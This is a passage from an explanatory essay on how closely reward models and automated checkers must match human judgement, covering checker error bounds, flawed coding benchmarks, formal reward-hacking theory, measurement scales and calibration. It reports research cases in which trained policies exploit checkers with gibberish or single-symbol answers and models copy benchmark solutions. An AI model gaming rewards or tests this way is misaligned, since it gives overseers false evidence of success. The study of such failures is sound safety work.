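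In training, however, the improved checker failed. After about 450 rounds, its scores rose sharply, while GPT-4o's scores for the same policy did not rise and later fell steeply. The policy had learned to answer with a single symbol, such as an opening brace, or with long gibberish, and the checker accepted these answers. So the checker that was more accurate on the fixed set was worse for training. Scores from a different language model, which gives its verdict without writing out any reasoning first, stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's throughout training.

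### When the tests themselves are wrong

Tests that check a program by running it can reject a program that works. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems that reviewers had already screened for quality. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* described an audit of 138 of them, which OpenAI chose because its model o3 did not solve them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked any fault they found. The audit found serious faults in the tests or the problem description in 82 of the 138 problems (59.4%). In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required particular implementation details and so failed many programs that worked.

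The 59.4% error rate applies only to the problems OpenAI picked, which were ones that a strong model kept failing. Unfair tests are one reason a strong model fails. If the other 362 problems were all sound, the rate for the whole benchmark would be 16.4%. This selection also made false positives hard to find, because a problem looks solved when its tests accept bad programs. Rajan looked for such tests directly. According to Gupta and Joshi, an attacker allowed repeated attempts found a known-incorrect program change that passed the tests on 28.5% of the SWE-bench Verified problems sampled.

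OpenAI had encouraged developers to switch to another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise coding evaluations* notes that the pass rate of leading models on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that OpenAI audited this benchmark too and withdrew its endorsement because roughly 30% of the tests were flawed. If only 70% of the tasks are sound, a model that passes 80% of them must be passing some flawed ones, which need not reflect skill. Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

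Formal proofs are probably the best case for exact checking. If the core of the proof-checking program Lean accepts a proof, the proof establishes its formal statement. But somebody had to translate the original problem into that statement, and if the translation is wrong, the proof may not solve the problem people wanted solved. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit by Ammanamanchi and colleagues, who reported 4,833 findings across five sets of formal problems. Some of the statements were empty, and others were impossible to prove.

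### What a clean test record shows

Suppose the hospital's developers build a checker that decides whether a cited source exists. They try it on 300 citations chosen at random, and it gets every one right. Let p be the chance that it is wrong about a random citation. If the trials are independent, the chance of n trials without an error is (1 - p)^n. To get a 95% upper bound on p, we find the value at which this chance drops to 5%:

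(1 - p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 - p) = ln(0.05), which is about -3. When p is small, ln(1 - p) is about -p, so the bound is:

p ≈ 3/n

For 300 clean trials, the bound is 1%. A checker that made mistakes 1% of the time would still get through 300 trials without an error about 5% of the time. The developers would need 30,000 clean trials to lower the bound to 1 in 10,000. No number of trials would lower it to zero, so testing a sample can't prove identity, although a single error would disprove it. An error rate of 1% may also be too high for training, since a run that scored a million citations could include 10,000 mistakes.

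The bound must also be calculated separately for false positives and false negatives. If 270 of the 300 citations were real and 30 were invented, the checker had only 30 chances to produce a false positive, so the upper bound on its false-positive rate is about 10%.

Trials can also easily fail to be independent. In a study that Gupta and Joshi cite, Xin found that a checker's errors had a correlation of 0.53 within groups of eight answers to the same question, though part of this may be because some questions are harder than others. The usual correction for clustered samples is to divide the number of trials by 1 + (8 - 1) × 0.53, which is 4.71. If the developers ran 304 clean trials by checking eight answers to each of 38 questions, these would be equivalent to only about 65 independent trials, and the bound would be nearly 5%.

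### Why the bound lapses during training

The error rate p is an average over the kinds of answers the developers sampled. The bound therefore holds only for a policy that produces those kinds in the same proportions, and training changes the proportions.

Suppose the citation checker wrongly accepts a blank reference, and that the untrained policy leaves 1 reference in 100,000 blank. A test of 300 references has a 99.7% chance of including no blank ones. But a training run that scores a million references would include about ten, and each would earn a reward. If every round of training doubled the odds of a blank reference, more than half of all references would be blank after 17 rounds. The checker's error rate would then be over 50%, even though the program had not changed since it passed the test.

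Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which Egashira and colleagues planted faults of this kind in a checker for arithmetic problems. The policy ended up solving 85.6% of problems at the first attempt with an accurate checker, but 0.6% with one that also accepted wrong answers containing the word "python". The policy did not exploit a fault that worked only half the time.

Random errors usually do much less damage, because the training method compares each answer's reward with the average for other answers to the same question. Suppose a checker accepts 10% of incorrect answers and rejects 20% of correct ones, regardless of their other features. Correct answers then receive an average reward of 0.8 and incorrect ones 0.1. The gap is 0.7 instead of 1, so the policy learns more slowly but in the right direction. When Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards for 40% of questions, one model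 still reached 72.0% on a mathematics test, against 75.9% with correct rewards. Another model collapsed when they reversed 30%, so this tolerance is unreliable. These results suggest that perfect agreement matters mainly because a policy might learn to exploit any regular exception.

The error rate does not necessarily rise when a bound no longer holds. Zhang trained a policy on programming problems whose tests let some wrong programs through, and the false positives did not increase over 800 steps. A training run can also go smoothly with an unsound checker. Before its extra training, the small language model that Huang and colleagues used as a checker accepted empty symbols as correct answers 23.6% of the time when they deliberately submitted them, yet their policy never exploited this weakness. They suspect that the policy was too weak to do so, in which case a stronger one might.

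Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring both kinds of error on the policy's own answers at the start and end of training, and deliberately attacking any checker that is a language model. The hospital's developers would need to draw a new sample of citations from the trained assistant. If the checker gets 300 of these right, the 1% bound holds again, but only until further training changes the assistant's answers.

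## Sameness of structure: same order, different numbers

Suppose that patients, on reflection, value answers A, B and C at 9, 8 and 6, while the hospital's reward model scores them 3, 1 and 0. The two sets of numbers share only their order, which is enough for some of a developer's purposes but not for others.

### Objects, relations and mappings

In logic, a structure is a set of objects together with the relations among them. Frigg and Nguyen (2017), in *Models and Representation*, stress that nothing else about the objects matters. They could be desks or planets, and a relation is just a list of the objects it holds between. The patients' ranking has three objects, A, B and C, and one relation, "better than", which holds for the pairs (A, B), (B, C) and (A, C). The scores form a structure too, in which "greater than" holds for (3, 1), (1, 0) and (3, 0).

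An isomorphism pairs the objects of two structures one to one, so that a relation holds between objects in one exactly when the corresponding relation holds between their partners in the other. If A ranks above B and B above C, pairing them with scores of 3, 1 and 0 preserves that order, and so does pairing them with 100, 99 and 2.

A homomorphism is looser because it can send several objects to the same partner and only has to preserve relations in one direction. Suppose a cruder reward model scores A at 1 and both B and C at 0. Whenever patients think one answer is at least as good as another, the first answer's score is at least as high. But the scores don't show that patients prefer B to C.

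Sometimes people don't yet know whether a relation holds. The philosophers Newton da Costa and Steven French allow for this with partial structures, in which a pair can stand in the relation, not stand in it, or be undecided. A partial isomorphism is a one-to-one mapping that matches the decided cases. If patients have compared A with B and with C, but never B with C, the developers can leave B and C undecided in the model too and check the other two pairs.

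### The case for structure, and its limits

Structuralists hold that models represent their targets through mappings of this kind. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one attraction of this view is that a mapping converts truths about the model into claims about the target. For example, if 3 is the highest score, then A is the best answer. Structuralism may also explain why mathematics is so useful in science, if mathematics is the study of structures.

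The same equations describe a swinging pendulum and a type of electric circuit, so isomorphism can't determine which of them a model is about. The simplest structuralist view also can't account for misrepresentation, because a model that gets its target's structure wrong is not isomorphic to the target and so would not represent it at all. Structuralists can avoid both problems by letting the model's user choose the target and treating isomorphism as a standard of accuracy.

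As Weisberg objected, that standard is all or nothing. A reward model that ranks 1,000 answers perfectly except for swapping two neighbours fails it, just as a random ranking does. Otávio Bueno and French reply that partial structures can accommodate mismatches. Frigg and Nguyen accept this for models that leave something out, but doubt that it works for models that distort. Newtonian models, for example, treat the sun as a perfect sphere, although it is a fiery ball with no well-defined surface. The swapped answers are also a distortion, because the reward model gives them a definite but wrong order.

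F. A. Muller suggests looking for a part of the model that is isomorphic to a part of the target. This works for the 1,000 answers, since removing one of the two swapped answers leaves 999 in the right order. Frigg and Nguyen object that some models that grossly distort their targets may have no such part. That seems a good reason not to require isomorphism of every model. Khosrowi suggests it only for complex structural features.

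A target also has no single structure. Frigg and Nguyen's example is methane, in which four hydrogen atoms are bonded to one carbon atom. The molecule can be described as five atoms related by bonds, or as four bonds related by sharing an atom. Both descriptions are correct, but they give different structures, because five objects can't be matched one-to-one with four.

What patients want can also be divided up in different ways. The objects can be single answers, ordered from best to worst, or policies, ordered by how good their answers are on average. A reward model may rank every answer correctly and still rank policies wrongly. For example, one policy might always give answer B, while another flips a coin between A and C. The first policy is better by the patients' values, at 8 against an average of 7.5. But the reward model gives the second a higher average score, 1.5 against 1, even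 though half of that policy's answers cite an invented article.

### Which changes of number are harmless

The coin-flip example depends on how far apart the scores are, which a ranking leaves out. In 1946, the psychologist S. S. Stevens distinguished four types of scale by asking which changes to the numbers preserve what they measure.

| Scale | Example | Harmless changes | What they preserve |
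|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Bus route numbers | Any relabelling that gives different things different labels | Which things are the same |
| Ordinal | Places in a race | Any change that keeps the order | Order |
| Interval | Degrees Celsius | Multiplying by a positive number and adding any number | Order and the ratios between gaps |
| Ratio | Length | Multiplying by a positive number | Order, the ratios between gaps and the ratios between values |

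For example, 10, 20 and 40 degrees Celsius are 50, 68 and 104 degrees Fahrenheit. The second gap is twice the first on both scales, but 20 is twice 10 while 68 is not twice 50. So it makes sense to say that one rise in temperature was twice another, but not that one day was twice as hot as another.

The reward model's scores of 3, 1 and 0 match the patients' values of 9, 8 and 6 on an ordinal scale but not on an interval scale. Patients place B two-thirds of the way up from C to A, while the reward model's scores put it one-third of the way up. Scores of 3, 2 and 0 would match on both scales. The mismatch could arise if a scolding tone annoys people when they compare answers but matters less to them on reflection.

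### What preference data leave open

Under the Bradley-Terry formula, people's choices determine only the gaps between scores. *Mind the Gap* (2026) points out that each gap equals the log-odds of the choice, which is the logarithm of the ratio of the chance that people pick one answer to the chance that they pick the other.

Let x be a question and y an answer to it. Now add any number c(x) that depends on the question alone:

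r'(x,y) = r(x,y) + c(x)

For two answers to the same question, c(x) cancels:

r'(x,y₁) - r'(x,y₂) = r(x,y₁) - r(x,y₂)

The developers could add 50 to the score of every answer about ibuprofen and subtract 20 from every answer about insulin, and the formula would fit their data equally well. This does no harm when they train the assistant, because patients choose the questions and the assistant can't raise its score by switching topic. But it would do harm if the hospital sent every answer scoring below zero to a pharmacist, who might then see all the good insulin answers but not the dangerous ibuprofen ones.

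People could determine these offsets by comparing answers to different questions. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, see no theoretical reason to avoid such comparisons. They also prove, under certain assumptions about how quality varies, that these comparisons make people's labels more accurate, because the answers tend to differ more in quality. In one calculation, people pick the better answer about 67% of the time, or 84% if the variance in quality is ten times as large. But it is hard to say whether a good answer about ibuprofen is better than a fair one about insulin, and people might instead judge which question is more important.

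The size of a gap also depends on an assumption about people's errors. Sun and colleagues derive the Bradley-Terry formula by assuming that each person misjudges each answer's value somewhat, and that the differences between these errors follow a logistic distribution, a bell curve with fairly heavy tails. Assuming a normal distribution instead gives an older model by the psychologist L. L. Thurstone. An 88% preference for A over B and a 73% preference for B over C imply gaps of 2 and 1 under Bradley-Terry, but about 1.18 and 0.62 under Thurstone. The two models predict that people will choose A over C 95% and 96% of the time, so it would take a lot of data to tell them apart. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) treats each score as a random quantity, which gives a more general model that includes Bradley-Terry as a special case. All these models give the same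 order for A, B and C, so the order depends less on the choice of model than the gaps do.

A majority's preferences may not even form an order, since a majority can prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. *Mind the Gap* notes that methods that can handle such cycles effectively do without reward models.

### When the right order is enough

Sun and colleagues argue that developers need only what they call order consistency, which means that a truly better answer always gets a higher score. This is enough if the assistant writes ten answers and sends the patient the one with the highest score. Replacing scores of 3, 1 and 0 with 100, 99 and 2 would not change which answer the patient gets.

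Sun and colleagues also try to show that a model that agrees with people's noisy choices will agree with the true order, but the guarantee is weaker than it sounds. With both error terms in their theorem set at 5%, the model must agree with people on 99.75% of comparisons, and people must pick the better answer at least 97% of the time for all but a small share of pairs. Even then, the model is guaranteed to order only 75% of pairs correctly, minus that share. In the paper's own calculations, people are right between 67% and 84% of the time, well short of the required 97%. The practical evidence is stronger. Sun and colleagues trained an ordinary classifier to predict whether an answer would win its comparison, without using the Bradley-Terry formula, and found it an effective alternative in tests that covered more than 12,000 runs.

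The usual kind of training, in which developers penalise the policy for drifting from its starting point, depends on the differences between scores and not only on their order. With the standard penalty, the best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to its starting probability times exp(r/β), where r is the answer's score and β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose A, B and C start out equally likely and β is 1. The patients' values would lead to probabilities of about 71%, 26% and 4%, while the reward model's scores lead to 84%, 11% and 4%. Adding a constant to every score still changes nothing, but doubling the scores has the same effect as halving the penalty.

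### Extra rewards that leave the best policy alone

Many tasks involve a sequence of actions, and designers often add rewards along the way to speed up learning. This is called shaping. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a way to do it safely. Choose any function Φ that gives each state a number, called its potential. When an action takes the system from state s to state s', add to the reward:

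γΦ(s') - Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount factor, a number below 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. The best policies stay the best for any choice of Φ. They also stay the best if the designer multiplies all the rewards by a positive number.

The reason is that the additions cancel. Over a run through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, they come to:

(γΦ(s₁) - Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) - Φ(s₁)) + ... = -Φ(s₀)

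Each state's potential is added once and subtracted once, except for the starting state's. The policy doesn't choose the starting state, so every policy gains or loses the same amount on average.

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) describes a world with two states, which can be pictured as a hospital storeroom and a ward. At each step, a robot chooses which of the two to be in next. It earns 3 for going from the storeroom to the ward with supplies, 2 for bringing used equipment back, 1 for waiting on the ward and 0 for waiting in the storeroom. It starts in either place with equal probability, and γ is 0.5.

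Suppose the robot shuttles back and forth. Let V be its total discounted reward starting from the storeroom and W its total starting from the ward. Then V = 3 + 0.5W and W = 2 + 0.5V, so V = 16/3 and W = 14/3, an average of 5.

Now give the ward a potential of 4 and the storeroom a potential of 0. Going to the ward earns an extra 0.5 × 4 = 2, for a total of 5. Returning to the storeroom loses 4, which turns its reward of 2 into -2. Waiting on the ward earns 1 + 2 - 4 = -1, and waiting in the storeroom still earns 0. Returning equipment used to have the second-highest reward and now has the lowest. But the policies keep their order:

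| Policy | Original value | Value with shaping | Value with a plain bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always choose the storeroom | 1 | -1 | 1 |
| Stay put | 1 | -1 | 5 |
| Always choose the ward | 3 | 1 | 11 |
| Shuttle back and forth | 5 | 3 | 9 |

In the last column, the designer adds 4 to the reward for every step that ends on the ward and subtracts nothing when the robot leaves. The best policy is now to go to the ward and stay there, which is worth only 3 by the original rewards. Ng and colleagues trace some well-known failures of shaping to rewards that don't come from a potential. They also prove that only additions that come from a potential are safe in general, though others may be safe in a particular environment.

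In the simplest case, the conversation is a single question x and ends after the answer. If the end has a potential of 0, shaping only subtracts Φ(x) from the reward, and Φ(x) depends only on the question. Preference data also leave a term of this kind undetermined.

Some changes to a reward preserve the best policy but not the order of the others. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) extends the 1999 result to the full set of transformations that preserve optimal policies. It also catalogues which changes to a reward affect various things people compute from it. Developers can use this to check whether the ambiguity left by their data matters for their intended use.

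### A formal definition of reward hacking

Developers can't count on training to find the best policy. They might therefore want a stronger assurance, that any change of policy which raises the proxy's value at least doesn't lower the true value. Skalse and colleagues call a proxy and a true reward hackable if there are two policies, π and π', such that:

J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π') and J_true(π) > J_true(π')

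J is a policy's expected total reward, with later rewards discounted. If no such pair exists, the proxy is unhackable.

The paper's first example is a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. If each clean room is truly worth 1, a proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it favours cleaning the attic alone over cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom equally is unhackable, as long as the robot follows a fixed list of rooms. Small changes in value can also matter. If the rooms are truly worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that counts each as 1 is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the same proxy wrongly favours cleaning the attic and bedroom, worth 2.5 together, over cleaning the kitchen alone.

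Chance makes the problem much worse. If the robot cleans the attic with a probability of 10% and otherwise does nothing, the proxy that ignores the kitchen assigns this a value of 0.1 and cleaning the kitchen a value of 0. The true values are 0.1 and 1, so the proxy ranks the two options in the wrong order.

Skalse and colleagues prove that if the policies include every way of choosing actions at random, any unhackable proxy must either rank all policies in exactly the same order as the true reward or give them all the same value. A proxy that gives every policy the same value is useless for training, so a useful unhackable proxy must rank policies exactly as the true reward does.

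### Why nothing short of the same order will do

The hospital's three answers illustrate the idea of the proof. Suppose training makes the assistant warmer, so that it gives answer B less often and A and C more often. Let q be the share of the replacements that are A. By the patients' values, a replacement is worth 9q + 6(1 - q) on average, which is more than B's 8 only if q is above 2/3. By the reward model's scores, it is worth 3q on average, which is more than B's 1 if q is above 1/3. When q is between 1/3 and 2/3, the score rises while the true value falls.

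The gap disappears only if the two break-even points are equal, which requires the reward model to score B exactly two-thirds of the way from C to A. The scores must therefore match the patients' values on an interval scale. If the reward model put B at 0.66 of the way, its scores would still favor the wrong option for values of q between 0.66 and 0.667.

The general proof replaces these shares with visit counts, which record how often a policy takes each action in each state, with later visits discounted. A policy's value is the sum of each visit count times its reward, so policies of equal value lie on a flat surface. Two such surfaces pass through any policy, one for the proxy and one for the true reward. If they are tilted differently, moving from that policy into one of the wedges between them raises the proxy's value and lowers the true value. If the set of policies allows small changes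 in every direction, some policy must lie in that wedge. An unhackable proxy must therefore have the same surfaces as the true reward, which means the same policies are tied. Since neither value can fall as the other rises, the policies are also in the same order.

### What restricting the policies changes

Skalse and colleagues show that this result still holds if we ignore bad policies and consider only those within some fixed amount of the best, however small. It also holds for nearly deterministic policies, meaning that in every state they take one action with probability at least, say, 99%. Both sets still allow small changes in every direction.

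The result does not hold for a finite set of policies, such as all the deterministic ones in a finite world. For such a set, every true reward has a non-trivial unhackable proxy that ranks policies differently. We can find one by gradually changing the true reward into its opposite, avoiding any reward that makes all policies equal. Two policies must tie before they can swap places, and the reward at the first tie is the proxy.

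The robot that carries supplies is another example. Suppose the true reward for waiting on the ward is 1.1 rather than 1. Staying put is then slightly better than always choosing the storeroom, though the two are equal under the original rewards. The original rewards are an unhackable proxy over the four policies in the table, because they never rank a worse policy above a better one, even though they tie two that differ. They become hackable if the robot can also choose at random.

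*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) includes a guarantee for an even smaller set, containing only a reference policy and the best policy under the repaired proxy. Moving from the reference policy to that best policy can't raise the proxy's value while lowering the true value. But the guarantee doesn't cover the many policies that training passes through on the way.

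*Correlated Proxies* (2024) objects that the definition of an unhackable proxy is clearly too restrictive, because it rules out everything except the true reward up to scaling. That slightly overstates the restriction, since shaping also preserves the order of policies, but the objection is fair. Skalse and colleagues themselves call their definition arguably too strict, because it treats a policy with a low score and a high true value as a failure, even if training would never find it. Their example is a robot that solves climate change while learning to wash dishes. They also say that a hackable proxy is far from guaranteed to be hacked. The theorem therefore leaves open whether training with an imperfect reward model will go wrong, but developers who want to be sure it won't must also control which policies training can reach, or check the policy afterwards.

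### Testing order and invariance

Since preference data don't determine each question's offset, developers should compare a reward model with patients one question at a time, by checking how often it puts two answers in the right order. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) proves that reducing the average squared error of the scores also lowers an upper limit on ordering errors. For instance, if every score is within 0.4 of the true value, the model will correctly order any two answers whose true scores differ by more than 0.8. But a large squared error doesn't necessarily mean the order is wrong, because adding 50 to every score makes the error enormous and leaves the order unchanged.

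The developers have to compare policies to find out that the hospital's reward model puts B in the wrong place between C and A, because testing single answers would not reveal it. They could show patients two batches of ten answers, one all B's and the other five A's and five C's, with the invented sources marked, and ask which assistant they would rather have. Patients with the values in this example would choose the B's, while the reward model gives the mixed batch a higher total. If the developers only use the model to pick the best of several answers, they can skip this test.

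The training procedure should also have invariances. *Generalizing while preserving monotonicity in comparison-based preference learning models* (2025) treats a preference for a over b of strength r as the same piece of data as a preference for b over a of strength -r. So swapping the two answers in a record and flipping the sign of r should not change what the model learns. Shuffling the records should not change it either. Developers can check this by retraining the reward model on swapped and shuffled data, subtracting each question's average score, and counting how many pairs of answers change order.

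## Closeness: how near a quantity must be

On the closeness reading, a model and its target share a quantitative feature if the model's value is within a stated margin of the target's. For example, if the margin is 0.25 points, a reward model that takes off 1.2 points for every hundred needless words matches patients who would take off 1 point.

The river model that scored 0 under identity scores 1 under closeness with a tolerance of 2%, because all ten of its quantities are within 2% of the river's. The model whose values are wrong by a factor of fifty still scores 0. Khosrowi grants that closeness avoids the excessive demands of identity, but he points out that it only works for features with a scale. It is hard to say, for example, how far one mechanism is from another.

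### Where the range comes from

Engineers testing a model aeroplane in a wind tunnel can use physics to work out how wide the range is before they run the test. Khosrowi suggests that physical theory may give them reason to believe that the model will predict the stalling angle only if its scaled dimensions are within a tight range of the real aeroplane's.

Economists who simulate a stock market have no such help. They give each simulated trader numbers for its appetite for risk, learning speed and tendency to copy other traders' strategies. They usually adjust these numbers until the simulated market reproduces known patterns of real ones, such as how often prices make extreme moves. But no theory implies that the traders' learning speed must be within, say, 5% of the real value for the model to predict well. Theory also doesn't settle how closely the simulation must reproduce the known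 patterns before economists can trust it on new cases, so they have only the advice that closer is better. Khosrowi doesn't find this surprising, because anyone who knew enough about markets to say how close is close enough would already have much of the understanding that the model was meant to provide.

The philosopher Paul Teller holds that only the details of each case can settle what counts as similar enough. Khosrowi finds this unsatisfactory, because if the details alone settle the question, it is unclear why anyone needs a general account of how models relate to their targets. In the market case, even the details don't settle it. Khosrowi thinks the type of model and the type of goal can at least narrow the range. An accurate numerical forecast needs tight ranges, while broad ones may be enough for a board like Schelling's. That seems right, but it doesn't specify how tight or broad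 the ranges should be.

### Why success can't define the range

Weisberg could reply that some range is close enough for the model to succeed, even if nobody knows what the range is. A feature would then be shared if it fell within that range.

Khosrowi objects that this would make the account empty. Suppose a market model predicts next year's price swings well, and an economist explains its success by saying that its learning speed is close enough to that of real traders. If "close enough" means "close enough for the model to predict well", the economist is saying that the model predicts well because its learning speed is close enough for it to predict well. One could say this of any successful model, whatever its learning speed. A real explanation requires a way to tell whether the model shares the feature with its target without first seeing whether the model succeeds.

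An unknowable range also conflicts with Weisberg's requirement that his account reflect judgements scientists can make. And a single parameter may have no such range, since a learning speed that works with one appetite for risk may fail with another.

These objections don't rule out a range that modellers work out from the model's purpose before they use it, as the engineers do. In his reply to Parker, Weisberg says that if a modeller wants to predict a quantity to a certain accuracy, that accuracy is the main standard, and errors in the quantities that contribute to the prediction matter only indirectly. So the modeller must first choose which quantity has to be close.

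### Miller's reversal

The choice of quantities can determine which of two models is closer to the truth. Suppose apples and bananas each cost 10 a kilo. Model 1 predicts 12 for apples and 8 for bananas, and model 2 predicts 11.5 for both. If a shopper buys single kilos, model 2 is closer, with an error of 1.5 rather than 2, but if she buys baskets that contain one kilo of one fruit and two of the other, model 1 is closer, with an error of 2 rather than 4.5.

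| | Truth | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 10 | 12 | 11.5 |
| b | 10 | 8 | 11.5 |
| a + 2b | 30 | 28 | 34.5 |
| 2a + b | 30 | 32 | 34.5 |

Model 2 is closer on both single prices, with errors of 1.5 instead of 2. But model 1 is closer on both baskets, with errors of 2 instead of 4.5, because model 1's errors go in opposite directions and partly cancel, while model 2's add up.

The basket prices contain exactly the same information as the single prices. If u = a + 2b and v = 2a + b, then:

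a = (2v - u)/3

b = (2u - v)/3

Anyone who predicts the basket prices has therefore also predicted the single prices, yet the two models swap places.

The philosopher David Miller, known for reversals of this kind, discussed them in *The accuracy of predictions* (1975). Fitelson (2011), in *Accuracy, Language Dependence and Joyce's Argument for Probabilism*, gives an example with two quantities, p and q, that could be the velocities of two objects. Suppose their true values are 0 and 1. One theory predicts 0.15 and 1.225, and a second predicts 0.1 and 1. The second is closer on p and exactly right on q. Now define two new quantities, x = q - 2p and y = 2q - 3p, whose true values are 1 and 2. The first theory implies 0.925 and 2, and the second implies 0.8 and 1.7, so the first is now closer on x and exactly right on y. Which theory has an exact match therefore also depends on the choice of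 quantities, so requiring identity instead of closeness would not avoid the problem.

The formulas that define x and y in terms of p and q also define p and q in terms of x and y, since p = y - 2x and q = 2y - 3x. If we call x and y artificial mixtures of the velocities, someone who had started with x and y could say the same of the velocities. According to Fitelson, Miller's result is much more general, and many comparisons between two false theories can be reversed in this way.

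### Replies to Miller

Philosophers have debated this problem as part of the larger question of what makes one false theory closer to the truth than another. They call this closeness truthlikeness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on truthlikeness illustrates Miller's argument with the weather. Suppose it is hot, rainy and windy. A forecast of cold, rainy and windy has one error, and a forecast of cold, dry and still has three.

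We could also call the weather "Minnesotan" if it is both hot and rainy or neither, and "Arizonan" if it is both hot and windy or neither. The true weather is hot, Minnesotan and Arizonan. The first forecast implies that it is cold and neither Minnesotan nor Arizonan, which makes three mistakes. The second implies that it is cold, Minnesotan and Arizonan, which makes only one. There is no purely logical reason to prefer the usual words, because we could define "rainy" in terms of "hot" and "Minnesotan" in the same way.

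One reply is that some properties mark real divisions in nature and others don't. The philosopher David Armstrong held that developed science has to find out which are which. But until it does, people may be unable to estimate which theory is closer to the truth. Someone who learned that it was raining, for instance, could not be sure that this counted in favour of a forecast of rain. Defenders can answer that there may be evidence about which properties are real, such as whether they enter into causal relations.

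Fitelson doubts that this reply works for the numbers 1 and 0 when they stand for true and false, though he notes that physical magnitudes such as velocity are different. Reward models may be closer to the true/false case, since people's preferences aren't inherently numerical.

Pavel Tichý replied instead that the two vocabularies don't describe the same possibilities. "Hot, rainy and windy" differs from "cold, rainy and windy" in one respect, but their supposed translations differ in three. If a possibility's distance from other possibilities is part of its identity, the translations are wrong and there is no contradiction. Raclavský, in *Conceptual Dependence of Verisimilitude*, also rejects Miller's demand that such comparisons survive translation. This reply has a problem too, because two groups of researchers could draw corresponding conclusions from what seems to be the same evidence,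 and one group would be close to the truth while the other was far from it. The encyclopedia presents this as worrying and suggests that realists may have to insist that some vocabularies are better than others.

People who use a model for a definite purpose can avoid most of this dispute. A shopper who buys single kilos should use model 2, and one who buys baskets should use model 1. Neither needs to know whether the price of apples is more natural than the price of a basket. Knowing the purpose is enough to choose a model, though it doesn't settle the philosophers' question of which model is closer to the truth overall. For a reward model, the quantities that matter are the differences in score between the candidate answers.

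### Tolerances that come from a decision

Suppose the hospital's assistant has drafted two answers to a new question. The full answer has a quality of 8 and is 400 words long. The short answer has a quality of 7 and is 100 words long. For this question, each hundred words actually reduces an answer's value to patients by 0.2 points. The full answer is then worth 8 - (4 × 0.2) = 7.2 and the short one 7 - 0.2 = 6.8, so the full answer is better.

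Suppose the reward model judges quality correctly but charges c points per hundred words. It prefers the full answer if:

8 - 4c > 7 - c

This simplifies to c < 1/3, so any cost below 1/3 gives the right choice. A reward model with a cost of 0.05 is off by 0.15 and chooses correctly. One with a cost of 0.35 is also off by 0.15 but wrongly chooses the short answer. Even a reward model that gave extra points for length would choose correctly. The tolerance therefore has no lower limit and can't be described by a range centred on the true value, like the one Weisberg used for the Froude number.

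The developers can calculate this tolerance from the two answers before using the reward model to choose between them, so it is not circular. They need to know only that the true penalty for length is below 1/3, not its exact value. But they do need trustworthy figures for quality, on the same scale as that penalty.

The acceptable range for the length penalty, the amount deducted per unit of length, depends on which answers are available. Two answers tie when the penalty equals the difference in their quality divided by the difference in their length. Suppose the assistant adds a padded answer with a quality of 8.1 and a length of 6. Its true value is 8.1 - 1.2 = 6.9, so the full answer is still the best of the three. But the padded answer ties with the full one at a penalty of 0.1/2 = 0.05, and a reward model with a lower penalty will choose the padded answer. The acceptable range now runs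 from 0.05 to 1/3. Training can produce a huge number of answers, some of which may tie at penalties very close to the true value of 0.2, so the range that guarantees the right choice may shrink to almost nothing.

Developers can avoid this by accepting small losses. If the reward model's penalty per unit of length is off by e, its comparison of two answers is off by e times the difference in their lengths, so it can only reverse true differences up to that size. If the developers will accept losing at most 0.1 points on any choice, and the answers never differ in length by more than 5 units, the penalty must be within 0.1/5 = 0.02 of its true value.

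This second tolerance is much narrower than the first, but it also covers answers nobody has seen yet, as long as their lengths stay within the limit. If training led the assistant to write answers that differed in length by 50 units, the same error of 0.02 could cause a loss of a full point.

### Calibration

Developers can also test how close a reward model's probabilities are to how often people choose each answer. The model is calibrated if people choose the favoured answer in 88% of the comparisons where it gives that answer a probability of 88%, and likewise for every other probability. Calibration is easier to check than how much length detracts from an answer, because developers can count people's choices.

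Checking calibration can reveal errors that checking only the order of scores would miss. Doubling scores of 3 and 1 to 6 and 2 keeps the order but raises the predicted chance that people will choose the first answer from 88% to 98%. If people actually choose it 88% of the time, the doubled scores overstate that chance, and using them in training would also weaken the effect of the drift penalty.

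The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). Developers sort comparisons into bins by predicted probability, such as 50-60% and 60-70%. In each bin, they find the gap between the average prediction and how often the predicted outcome occurred. They then average the gaps, giving bins with more comparisons more weight:

ECE = Σ (n_b/n) × |observed_b - predicted_b|

Here n_b is the number of comparisons in bin b, and n is the total number. Suppose the hospital's developers test the reward model on 400 comparisons. In 100 of them, it gives its favoured answer a probability of 90%, but people choose that answer only 75 times. In the other 300, it gives a probability of 60%, and people choose the favoured answer 186 times, or 62%. The ECE is 0.25 × 0.15 + 0.75 × 0.02 = 0.0525, which seems small even though the reward model's most confident predictions were off by 15 percentage points.

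A low ECE doesn't mean that the predictions are useful. If the developers include every pair in both orders, a reward model that always predicts 50% has an ECE of 0, even though it can't tell good answers from bad. Errors can also cancel within a bin. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (Thies, Bengs and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a weather model that predicts a 30% chance of rain. It can be right on average even if rain falls on 20% of those days under one seasonal pattern and 40% under another. Similarly, the hospital's reward model could be overconfident about insulin and underconfident about ibuprofen, and still look well calibrated.

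### How well calibrated reward models are

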